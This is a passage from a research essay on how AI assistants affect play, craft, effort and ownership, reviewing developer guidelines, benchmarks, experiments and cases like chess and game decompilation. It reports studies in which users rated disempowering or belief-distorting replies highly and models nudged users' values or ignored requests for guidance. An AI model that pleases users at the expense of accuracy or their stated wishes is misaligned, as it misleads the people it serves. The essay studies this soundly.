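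It is hard to tell from outside whether this has happened anywhere, but some entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) look like mild cases. In January 2026, the company cut one model's thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. In March, it recommended a new model partly for delivering what people asked for with "less back and forth". That suits someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed, but someone who wants a little help writing a song mostly wants the back and forth.

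Still, wanting a quick answer is a real preference, and OpenAI describes its adjustments as a search for the best balance between speed and quality. According to the same notes, the company later in March reduced teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in one model's replies, even though they presumably kept some people chatting. So developers can notice when a measure is misleading, at least when the result is that irritating. They may not notice when a good song arrives too soon, because users are unlikely to complain about it.

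### What the developers ask for

Developers' published aims are broader than high ratings, which makes the charge of neglect harder to prove. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description, used in training, of how it wants its assistant Claude to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that by helpfulness they do not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They want Claude to consider what the user is asking for, the deeper goal behind it, and the unstated standards an answer should meet. They also want Claude to respect the user's right to make her own decisions and to give weight to her long-term flourishing.

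One of their examples, which comes close to craft, is a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay. The user probably doesn't want radical changes, so rewriting the content would interpret the request too liberally. Reading the request narrowly protects work the user has already done. The wedding request is harder because there is no draft to protect.

The passage on reliance is more useful here. Askell and Carlsmith consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would "endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can supply it. That changes if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. This is a test of informed preference, so Claude has to guess from one line about a wedding what the woman would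 endorse.

Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it shouldn't keep checking in during simple tasks that it carries out for the user. They regard supporting a person's growth as a sign of real care, and moralizing as disrespectful. They also object to an assistant that gives watered-down help without telling the user why. So a Claude that followed the document could leave room for the woman's songwriting or mention it as an option, but it could not secretly hold back a finished song in the hope that she would write her own.

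OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its counterpart to Anthropic's document, puts more emphasis on freedom. It aims to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to adapt the assistant to their needs, as far as safety allows. To avoid paternalism, OpenAI prefers to make as many of its instructions as possible into defaults that context can override. It illustrates the need for defaults with a request for code, where the assistant could explain the code in detail or just provide code that runs. A learner would want the explanation and a busy engineer only the code, and either can say so. The wedding request is similar, but fewer people would think to say which kind of help they wanted.

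In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which neither developers nor users can override. It discourages language or behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, with examples about emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. The section mostly protects ties to other people. Its examples would not apply to a woman who gives up songwriting because the assistant is quicker but still has as many friends as ever. An update in August 2026 mainly concerned teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and honesty about what the assistant can do.

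These documents are good evidence that developers have thought beyond the literal request. But they describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies admit that the models don't always behave that way.

### How users rated conversations that could disempower them

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. AI models classified the conversations, and the researchers saw summaries of groups of similar cases.

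Severe potential was rare, and the most common kind, in which Claude could have led someone into false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in those about software development.

The cases most like the wedding song are those in which people relied on Claude for what to say to someone. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, relatives or romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many immediately regretted it, saying "It wasn't me". A wedding song is also a personal message in the user's name, so the user could regret it too, though a toast that sounds slightly off is less serious than a breakup text.

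Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned false beliefs, value judgments or actions. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values, but above average when they had come to believe something false.

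The low ratings partly reflect how the researchers identified those cases, which was often by the user's regret. But the pattern suggests that ratings depend on what users have noticed by the time they give them. A user who sends the message, regrets it and comes back to complain will give a thumbs down, but one who rates the conversation before sending the message, or never works out what went wrong, probably won't. If the loss is a song a user never got round to writing, she may have nothing to notice.

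This evidence has limits. People choose whether to leave a rating, and those who do may not be typical of users. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also say that people may have a robust desire to defer to others. If so, the high ratings would reflect something they do want.

A further experiment tested a reward model. The researchers wrote, with an AI's help, 360 conversations that were likely to tempt Claude into a disempowering reply. They generated 32 replies to each and used a reward model to pick the best from larger and larger batches. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common as the batches grew. They became neither much more nor much less common. This reward model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and it didn't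 show the strong preference for disempowering replies that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest. But it didn't reliably select against them either. The AI that graded the replies for disempowerment was inconsistent, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

None of this measures the loss of play or craft. Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave most loss of skill out of their definition. A sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered by that definition, unless she needed the skill to see the world accurately or to act on her values. That is sensible for a study of disempowerment, but it leaves out most of what is lost when a sailor who loved the stars for their own sake slowly stops looking at them. She would count only if her love of navigation was one of her deeper values and using GPS went against it, and a transcript of her asking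 for a route would hardly show that.

### Assistants that answer when asked to guide

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether assistants leave people anything to do. In *HumanAgencyBench*, they scored 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency. One AI model wrote 500 requests for each behaviour, and another marked the replies, starting from 10 points and deducting for specific faults. Three of the behaviours are relevant to play and craft.

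| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score | Some individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% | Four of the newest models 62% to 81% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value that conflicts with a conventional benefit | 42.1% | Meta's models 56.2%, Anthropic's 25.1% |

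In one of the learning tests, a statistics student asks why a measure of fit keeps falling as she adds variables to her model, and asks the assistant to walk her through it without explaining directly. Claude 3 Haiku explained it directly and scored zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that she build a small dataset, add random variables and watch what happened, and got full marks. Most replies were more like Haiku's, typically giving a detailed explanation and then stating the answer at the end.

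This is a failure even by the standard of stated preferences, because the student said what she wanted and didn't get it, so criticising it doesn't require a theory of welfare. It also makes the wedding case look worse, since an assistant that gives the answer when asked not to is unlikely to hold back for someone who said nothing. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have optimised the models for answering questions, where the whole objective is to state the correct answer. That would fit the account of reward models well, although the benchmark can't show which part of training was responsible.

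The results for clarifying questions are more encouraging. Twelve of the older models scored below 10%, meaning they almost never asked, while GPT-5 and other recent models asked much more often, so this behavior can evidently be changed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that more questions aren't always better. An experienced user may know that her request is ambiguous and prefer a good guess to a delay.

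In the tests of value manipulation, users care strongly about something eccentric, such as palindromes, and must choose between it and something like money. The tests measure whether the assistant helps them on their own terms or nudges them toward the money. On average the models did badly, and Anthropic's did worst, although they scored highest across the six behaviours overall. The grass-counter might be nudged in the same way. Much play looks pointless to anyone who doesn't share the player's interest, so an assistant that keeps bringing up the sensible option would serve hobbyists poorly. However, the tests used odd values mainly to avoid triggering the models' safety rules, and an assistant may be right to ask at least one question when someone turns down a better job because of a palindrome.

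Each test consists of a single request and a single reply, and the learning tests are mostly about coursework, where a student usually wants to gain the skill. The woman may just want to enjoy the evening. The marking seems reasonably sound. The AI judge agreed with the average of several human judges better than individual humans did, but two leading AI judges agreed with each other less about learning than about anything else in the benchmark. The models tested are also dated, and OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. So "systematic neglect" fairly describes how models from 2025 and earlier handled requests for guidance. It fits their willingness to ask questions less well, because that was improving quickly, and the scores can't show how current assistants behave.

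### A flourishing benchmark without play

Developers tend to improve what they can measure, so it matters whether measures of a good life include play. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the broadest attempts at such a measure, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Its 1,229 questions cover seven dimensions: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Of the 28 models tested, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100.

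Play and craft are not among the seven dimensions. AI judges mark the free-text answers using 25 questions, none of which mentions play, making things or doing things oneself. A reply that encouraged someone to take up the guitar could still earn credit under happiness or meaning. A reply might also earn a point for prompting further discussion or introspection by asking guiding questions, but that is only one of 32.5 possible points, or about 3%.

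The omission of play is odd given where the benchmark's dimensions come from. Most of them go back to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who chose his main domains because people nearly everywhere want them and because each is an end in itself. On Finnis's account, play is clearly an end in itself, and arguably people nearly everywhere want it too. The benchmark also includes financial stability, which Hilliard and colleagues say is not an end in itself. Its designers added faith on other grounds, since VanderWeele treated religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a main component of it. If the benchmark can include means to a good life, it could surely include play.

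But adding play as an eighth dimension wouldn't help the woman with the wedding much. More than three-quarters of the questions have fixed correct answers, and the published examples of the rest ask for advice, such as how to build deeper relationships or whether to pay off debt before saving. The questions test what an assistant tells people about living well, not how it behaves when given a task. An assistant could recommend songwriting to everyone who asked about hobbies and get full marks for play, even if it wrote every song that anyone requested.

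The marking scheme would also be a problem because it gives credit for strongly encouraging or persuading the user to act in line with the dimension in question. Applied to play, it would reward an assistant for steering people toward playing games or the guitar, whether or not they had asked for encouragement.

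## Experiments on what AI help does to effort, enjoyment and ownership

Suppose the woman accepts the assistant's song for the wedding. If she would still write the next one as happily as before, she has lost at most a few evenings of writing. But if the help makes her give up sooner or find writing alone dull, she could lose much more. Researchers have begun to test for such effects, mostly with arithmetic, code and office writing, which few people do for fun.

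The more convincing experiments assign people at random to work with or without AI, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the AI's help. Researchers often express the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Giving up when the help stops

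In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each solution, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

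The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table shows how people did on the final three problems, when nobody had help.

| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never helped | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
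| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, reasoning that these people couldn't do fractions. But people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. The exclusions, which included a few for failed attention checks, removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had help. This probably left more people who were weak at math in the group that had help.

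In the second experiment, all participants first tried three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the unaided group a sidebar containing solutions these participants had already seen, so that both groups lost a sidebar before the final problems. The difference in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6 (from a d of 0.45 to 0.20), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.24).

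In the reading experiment, both differences were clear, with a d of 0.42 for each. So the finding that people who had help solved fewer problems once it was gone is consistent, but the evidence that they gave up more easily is weaker. Skipping also depends on how hard the problems are, not only on motivation. Someone who has copied 12 answers has had less practice, so the last three problems are harder for her and more tempting to skip. Participants also received a flat fee, which gave them little reason to keep trying.

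After the second experiment, the researchers asked participants who had the assistant how they had used it. About 61% had mainly taken answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they hadn't used it. Those who took answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the participants who never had an assistant.

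People chose for themselves whether to take hints or answers, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers aren't. The people who had the assistant but never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the unaided group, even though neither had used any help. People who ignore free answers are probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, and three easy problems at the start might not have revealed this. If such differences can produce this 12-point gap, they could also produce the 12-point gap between the people who took answers and the unaided group.

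### Learning less, and sometimes more

An assistant can also reduce how much people learn from a task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI. The programmers who'd had the assistant scored about 4 points lower (Cohen's d = 0.74), and on average they hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. The difference was largest on questions about finding bugs, probably because the unaided programmers had run into more errors and learned to spot them by fixing them themselves.

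Both groups said they had enjoyed the work a lot. The programmers who learned less also rated their own learning lower, so they noticed something, even though their enjoyment gave them no obvious reason to feel they were missing anything.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four programmers who pasted in its code finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two had the assistant write the code but asked it questions until they understood the code, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and again people chose how to use the assistant. Still, the last two programmers show that having an assistant write code doesn't always stop someone from learning how it works.

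At least one experiment found the opposite overall result. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an assistant and later tested everyone without it, under supervision. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. People who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The review also describes a study of 117 people by Fan and colleagues, in which ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned or to their intrinsic motivation (their interest in doing the task for its own sake).

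These losses may be narrower than people fear. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) accept that relying on AI can weaken particular skills, but they doubt that it erodes basic cognitive abilities. Training makes people better at the exercise they practise but hardly improves those abilities. If practice can't raise them much, a lack of practice may not lower them much either.

This is reassuring about intelligence but not about craft, where people care about the particular skill. If ten years of ready-made songs left the woman a worse lyricist, having as good a memory as ever would hardly console her.

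### Enjoyment and boredom

Fortune (2025) reported on the largest set of experiments on motivation, four studies by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues. About 3,500 people did ordinary office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. Among those who started with ChatGPT, intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20%.

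Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, describe these changes as coming after people had used AI, and as larger than among people who had relied on their own effort. On this reading, people were bored by going back to working alone. Someone who always had an assistant might never feel this boredom, but the woman could feel it if she sat down to write her own song after a year of ready-made ones. It is harder to say whether she would feel it as strongly, because few people much enjoy writing a performance review even before they have tried ChatGPT.

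Carson and colleagues asked people to recall two pieces of creative work from their own lives, one made alone and one made with AI, and to rate both. The three studies included 651 people in total from the United States and Britain, all of whom used AI at least twice a week. The first two studies asked about intrinsic motivation, such as how much people had been trying to learn something new or express their true selves.

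| Average rating out of 7 | Alone, first study | With AI, first study | Alone, second study | With AI, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Positive feelings | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Feeling authentic | 6.1 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

People also felt more guilt and shame about work they had made with AI. In the second study, which measured these feelings more carefully, the averages were all below 2 out of 7, so few people felt strong guilt or shame.

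The comparison has a serious weakness, because participants chose when to use AI. People may turn to an assistant mostly for projects they care less about, in which case the low motivation came first. The kinds of work also differed somewhat. In the second study, 59 of the 250 participants chose a craft, hobby or DIY project as the thing they had made alone, but only 25 chose one as the thing they had made with AI. Carson and colleagues deliberately relied on memories because they reasonably doubted that anybody would put much love into a task set by a researcher. Relying on memories makes their study the closest of these to the wedding song, but it also means that they can't show that AI caused the difference.

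Interviews help explain why people might feel this way. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (Tran, Harper and Price, 2026), 13 engineering students talked about an introductory programming course. Eight said they felt less accomplished after using AI, and one said that work done with it "felt more artificial". Students who used AI only to explain things or help with a stubborn bug described a smaller loss than those who had it write their code.

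Some students enjoyed the work more with AI. Two found that it made fixing errors easier or less tedious. A third, who wrote computer games for fun, said that AI had made his personal projects more enjoyable, partly because he liked working with it. His games are the clearest example of a hobby in the interviews, and his experience goes against the general pattern. One student is weak evidence, but his case suggests that working with an assistant can become part of the fun.

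Knowing that AI could do the work discouraged some students whether or not they used it. One who found coding exciting said it was sometimes demoralising to spend so long on something an AI could finish in seconds. An assistant can't prevent this by withholding help, because the student already knows what it could do. But the interviewers had shown every student a one-minute video of AI writing code, which may have made the comparison more vivid than usual.

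Nearly all the students said they preferred to learn through effort, but nearly all were also tempted to take shortcuts. When Shen and Tamkin first tried out their experiment, 35% of the people they had asked to work without AI used it anyway. Those people were paid workers with little reason to care about the task, whereas the students had chosen their degrees and often believed in doing the work.

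### Help that makes a task possible

Other reviews and experiments, cited in *Generative AI an academic equalizer?*, have found that university students became more motivated when they had AI help. The paper suggests that quick, tailored help makes people feel capable, and that having more choices makes them feel in charge. This is plausible for people who would otherwise be stuck. Research on flow has found that problems that are too hard make people anxious, so help that brings a problem within reach could make it more absorbing.

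Which part of the work people keep also seems to matter. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that workers who have only a passive role in the early, creative stages can be less satisfied and produce worse work. The effect may be worse for stronger writers, who presumably had more to contribute. The same assistant might therefore delight a beginner and frustrate an expert, and the woman's reaction to a finished chorus would depend a good deal on whether she could have written one herself.

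AI help may also let beginners finish things they couldn't finish alone. In a trial run with 20 people, Shen and Tamkin found that about 60% of those working alone completed both tasks in 35 minutes, compared with 90% of those with the assistant. Many of the unaided programmers had got stuck on details of Python unrelated to what they were meant to learn, so the researchers added hints about those details to the main study. A good assistant could do the same for a new songwriter by explaining how to write down a chord, so that she could get on with the song.

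Most of these experiments assign everyone the task, so they can't detect the largest benefit or harm to effort, enjoyment and ownership, which comes from AI changing whether people start an activity at all. Outside the laboratory, some people will write a song only because an assistant makes it feasible, and others will never start one because they can get a song without writing it. An experiment that compares two ways of writing a song leaves out both groups. Studies that ask people to recall past projects still miss the second group, who have no project to recall.

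### Feeling that the work is one's own

People seem to identify less with work that an AI helped them make. In all three studies by Carson and colleagues, participants felt less authentic about work they had made with AI, and the difference in authenticity was larger than the difference in motivation. They also thought this work contained less of their love. In the second study, differences in perceived love statistically accounted for about 55% of the difference in authenticity.

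The researchers then tried to test whether love was the cause. They asked some people to think about the parts of their solo work they had felt passionate about, and others to think about the parts they had felt indifferent to. This barely changed how much love people thought the work contained, so the experiment couldn't show whether love affects authenticity. People may just rate anything they made alone more generously. Even the work made with AI scored around 5 out of 7 for authenticity, so most participants hadn't felt like frauds.

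In the second study, people who gave the AI a more central role felt only slightly less authentic (a correlation of −0.13). Carson and colleagues take this to mean that almost any use of AI reduces authenticity. But participants may have been reacting partly to the idea of AI, which many people in both countries distrust. If so, the difference in authenticity might shrink as using an assistant comes to seem normal, even if people handed over as much work as before.

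Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment, *Optimized but Unowned*, and looked at what participants did afterwards. Early in 2026, they asked 470 American adults who hadn't made New Year's resolutions to write at least 100 words reflecting on the past year. One group then wrote three goals based on their reflections. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three goals from each person's reflection, and participants retyped them word for word so that both groups did a similar amount of typing.

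The AI's goals scored much higher on the usual standards for well-formed goals, such as being specific and having a deadline, averaging 4.7 out of 5 compared with 3.7 for the goals people had written themselves. Human raters who checked a sample agreed. But participants felt much less ownership of the AI's goals (4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.2 for their own; d = 1.38) and much less commitment to them (4.5 compared with 6.1; d = 1.19). People who generally doubted their own abilities lost the most ownership, although they may be the most likely to want this sort of help.

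Two weeks later, 332 of the participants came back. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken a concrete step toward at least two of their three goals, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. This is the most striking result in any of these studies, although Chi and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of what they had done.

The experiment shows that people are less likely to pursue goals that someone else gives them, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. No group received goals from a friend or a human coach, which might have had the same effect. Participants also couldn't reject or edit what the AI had written. Their ratings of whether each goal reflected what they truly wanted averaged 4.9 for the AI's goals and 6.3 for their own. Chi and colleagues think the AI's goals seemed less important because people didn't feel that they owned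 them. A simpler explanation may be that the model, given a short reflection, sometimes got people's goals wrong, and they sensibly ignored the ones they didn't have.

Help that leaves people to set their own goals has had milder effects. Chi and colleagues describe two studies by Schimpf and others. In one, a chatbot helped people improve their goals but didn't make them more committed to them. In the other, people with an AI coach made more progress over two weeks than people with no support, but no more than people who filled in a written questionnaire. These results suggest that an assistant can help people think about their goals without making them less committed, though a written questionnaire may work as well.

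Ownership matters especially for self-directed effort. If an assistant decides that the wedding song should be about the couple's first holiday and leaves the woman to find the rhymes, she may work hard all evening on a song that doesn't feel like hers.

### Friction, or effort that people justify afterwards

*Against frictionless AI*, by the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), could explain many of these results. They use "friction" for the difficulty people experience in pursuing a goal, which is often frustrating but also shows them what they are getting wrong. They argue that people who struggle to remember and reorganise information understand it better. Effort also makes people feel competent and gives a task a sense of purpose, and people who have learned to value the process are more willing to persevere. An assistant that goes straight to the result removes these benefits.

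Zohar and colleagues also fear a vicious circle, in which people with AI make less effort, lose some of their motivation, and then depend on AI even more. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. After a run of instant answers, people may expect every task to take seconds, so ordinary work feels slow. And people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are reasonable, but the fraction experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour and didn't test either. Even the study of goals followed people for only two weeks, which is far too short to detect a vicious circle that might take years to develop.

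Zohar and colleagues argue that more friction is better only up to a point, in reply to the objection that their argument might seem to count against washing machines too. Washing machines remove drudgery that taught people little, while AI also removes moderate difficulty that does people good, and does so in intellectual and creative work. Drum machines and autofocus did some of this earlier, but never for so many activities at once. Telling good friction from bad is a harder problem, because the same task, such as debugging, can teach one programmer something and be only a chore for another.

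They think that beginners have the most to lose from AI help, because beginners still need to develop skills and perseverance, whereas experienced people can use AI to save time. They are right about learning, but they treat effort mostly as a means to knowledge or perseverance. An experienced joiner has little left to learn from cutting another dovetail, but she might still be sorry to let a machine do it.

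A rival explanation is that people merely justify effort they have already spent. People don't like to think they have wasted an evening, so they persuade themselves that the result was worth it. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that people liked a group more if they had gone through a more severe initiation. Research on the IKEA effect has found that people value a product more when they have assembled it themselves, whatever its quality.

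Much of the evidence for friction fits this explanation equally well. For example, Zohar and colleagues report that people demand as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished writing by AI. The researchers think people find their own prose more meaningful because they worked on it, but a sceptic would say that the work leads people to overvalue it.

Carson and colleagues ruled out effort justification for only some of their results, although they say that they ruled it out. In their second study, they adjusted for how much effort people thought each work had taken. People still felt less authentic, less loving and less positive about the work they had made with AI. But there was no longer a difference in intrinsic motivation or in how good people thought the work was.

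That disappearance doesn't support the sceptic either. If AI makes people less motivated by removing effort, as Zohar and colleagues believe, then comparing works that took equal effort would hide the effect they predict. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary effort and meaning independently. For instance, they could have some people work hard at writing a song and others work equally hard at copying one out. If effort justification explained the whole effect, both groups should become equally fond of what they produced.

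*Against frictionless AI* also reports that a task feels most meaningful when it takes moderate effort, and less so when it takes a great deal. This suggests that people aren't only justifying their effort, since the hardest tasks would then need the most justifying and feel the most meaningful. But those tasks may feel less meaningful just because some people give up on them. The paper also reports that making a pointless task harder makes it feel more purposeful, which looks much more like self-persuasion. This is a problem for anyone who uses people's sense of meaning to show that difficulty is good for them, because Joe, who counts grass for twelve hours a day, would presumably report plenty of meaning.

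Both explanations are probably partly right. The programmers who fixed their own bugs learned more, and self-persuasion can't explain their higher quiz scores. It can much more easily explain ratings of love and authenticity.

### When lower motivation is a loss

Even a lasting fall in motivation would be bad for people only on some accounts of welfare. Someone who skips a fraction problem in a paid survey is probably not worse off on any account. The concern is more serious when people lose motivation for activities they would otherwise have cherished.

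On the preference account, a woman who loses interest in songwriting is worse off only if her earlier preferences still count, or if she would prefer, on reflection, to have kept the interest. Some of the programming students seem to have had this kind of reflective preference. Many wanted to be people who do their own work, and some used AI in ways they saw as conflicting with their values. The participants who ignored the AI's goals may have lost nothing if those goals were never really theirs.

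A hedonist would look at enjoyment, where the results are mixed. The programmers with an assistant enjoyed their task about as much as the others did, but people remembered their AI-assisted creative work less fondly. A hedonist would also want to know what people did with the time they saved, which these studies don't cover.

On an objective-list account of well-being that includes achievement, losing skill matters most, because it makes later achievements less likely even if the person is content. Feelings of ownership matter less in themselves, since someone can achieve a great deal without feeling that the work is hers, or feel proud of work she hardly did.

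Effort justification also has different implications on each account. Suppose the woman loves her song only because she worked hard on it. A simple hedonist will count her delight in full. On most preference accounts, her attachment to the song also counts, unless she would lose it once she understood where it came from. Effort justification most weakens the claim that the effort was good in itself, because it shows how people could come to believe this even if it were false.

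None of these experiments concerned play, and the only hobbies in them are ones that people remembered or mentioned in interviews. For a more direct test, researchers could recruit people who already write songs for pleasure and give a randomly chosen half of them an AI assistant for six months. They could then measure how many songs people began on their own initiative, how much they enjoyed writing them, and whether those with the assistant still wrote songs after it was taken away.

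## What happens to a pursuit when machines do it better

A trial with hobby songwriters could show how an assistant affects each of them, but not songwriting as a shared pursuit. People who share a pursuit teach each other, compete, perform and sometimes get paid. The pursuit can thrive while some of its best people quit, or collapse while most participants still love it. Machines now do much of the central task in chess, Go, game decompilation and mathematics better or faster than people, and these pursuits have fared very differently.

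### Chess and Go

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat anyone alive. Huge numbers of people still play. According to Averre's *Chess is booming* (2026), Chess.com, one of several large chess sites, had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million, though many are surely dormant. Members played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and smartphones, so superhuman machines probably didn't cause it, but they clearly didn't prevent it.

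This is less surprising than it sounds, because nearly every chess player has always known of people who could easily beat them. For a club player, losing to a phone is much like losing to a grandmaster. Only the few people who might have become the best at chess lost that hope when machines surpassed them.

In Go, that handful included Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat him four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the top player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. But he later told the New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game.

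Other professionals kept playing Go, though one of its greatest players had lost what he loved about it. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players' moves improved after AlphaGo, and more of them were new. Some of this is presumably imitation of the machines, but it probably wouldn't have happened if the game were dying.

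The chess grandmaster Judit Polgar and Erno Rubik, the inventor of the Rubik's Cube, think that most people can keep what matters in a pursuit when machines do it better. In *How can humans prosper in the AI era?* (2026), they point out that robots solve puzzles more efficiently than people do, yet people still enjoy unscrambling a cube. Rubik has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right that people still enjoy it. Polgar and Rubik worry more that people will lose the experience of thinking, failing and discovering.

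### Game decompilation

Decompilation is a hobby in which people work out source code that would produce a finished video game. In the strictest form, the new code has to compile into exactly the same program as the original. A moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years. Some people do this to find glitches that help them finish a game faster, and others to modify old games, run them on new machines or preserve lost code. Koebler (2026) notes in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that a few do it just for the challenge.

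The website decomp.dev tracked how much of each game volunteers had finished in these projects. On 15 October 2026, its pseudonymous founder, Encounter, announced that the site would close. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra greatly speed up the work because they can follow complicated directions and write natural-looking code.

Encounter's explanation is mostly about people, although Koebler's headline blames AI for making the hobby too easy. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter doesn't think AI is the main problem and accepts that it can help when people use it properly. Encounter blamed people who copied unfinished projects, had an AI "finish" them, and contributed almost nothing to the originals. Others raced to release barely working PC versions of games while volunteers were still decompiling them. Encounter could no longer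 keep track of which projects people were leading.

The progress scores also stopped working as motivation. Encounter had designed the site to make decompilation a bit like a game, and watching the percentage rise kept people going when every fraction of a percent took real effort. The simple score did little harm while effort was the only way to raise it, but once anybody could raise it by paying for AI, it became what Encounter calls "a hollow numbers game".

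Encounter also says that decompilation was meant mainly for research, by people who loved these games and wanted to know how they worked. Anyone can still take a game apart for that reason, and individual projects may well continue without the site. But AI has damaged the shared project, in which each volunteer's small contribution mattered because the others needed it.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians have more to lose than hobbyists, because mathematics is also their job. In 2026, AI began to solve problems that had occupied them for decades. In November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed.

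Shortly before that, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three mathematics researchers at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. They published the results in October 2026 as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Romero (2026) reports the main figures in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
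| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | About 70% | 9% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |
| Prospects of a permanent job | 76% | 7% |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 of the respondents would feel "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy".

These results are bleak, though they probably overstate the mood a little. The survey began as a small questionnaire for one department and then spread, according to *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech. Worried people may therefore have been more likely to answer it. It also records what people expected during a few alarming months, not how many have left.

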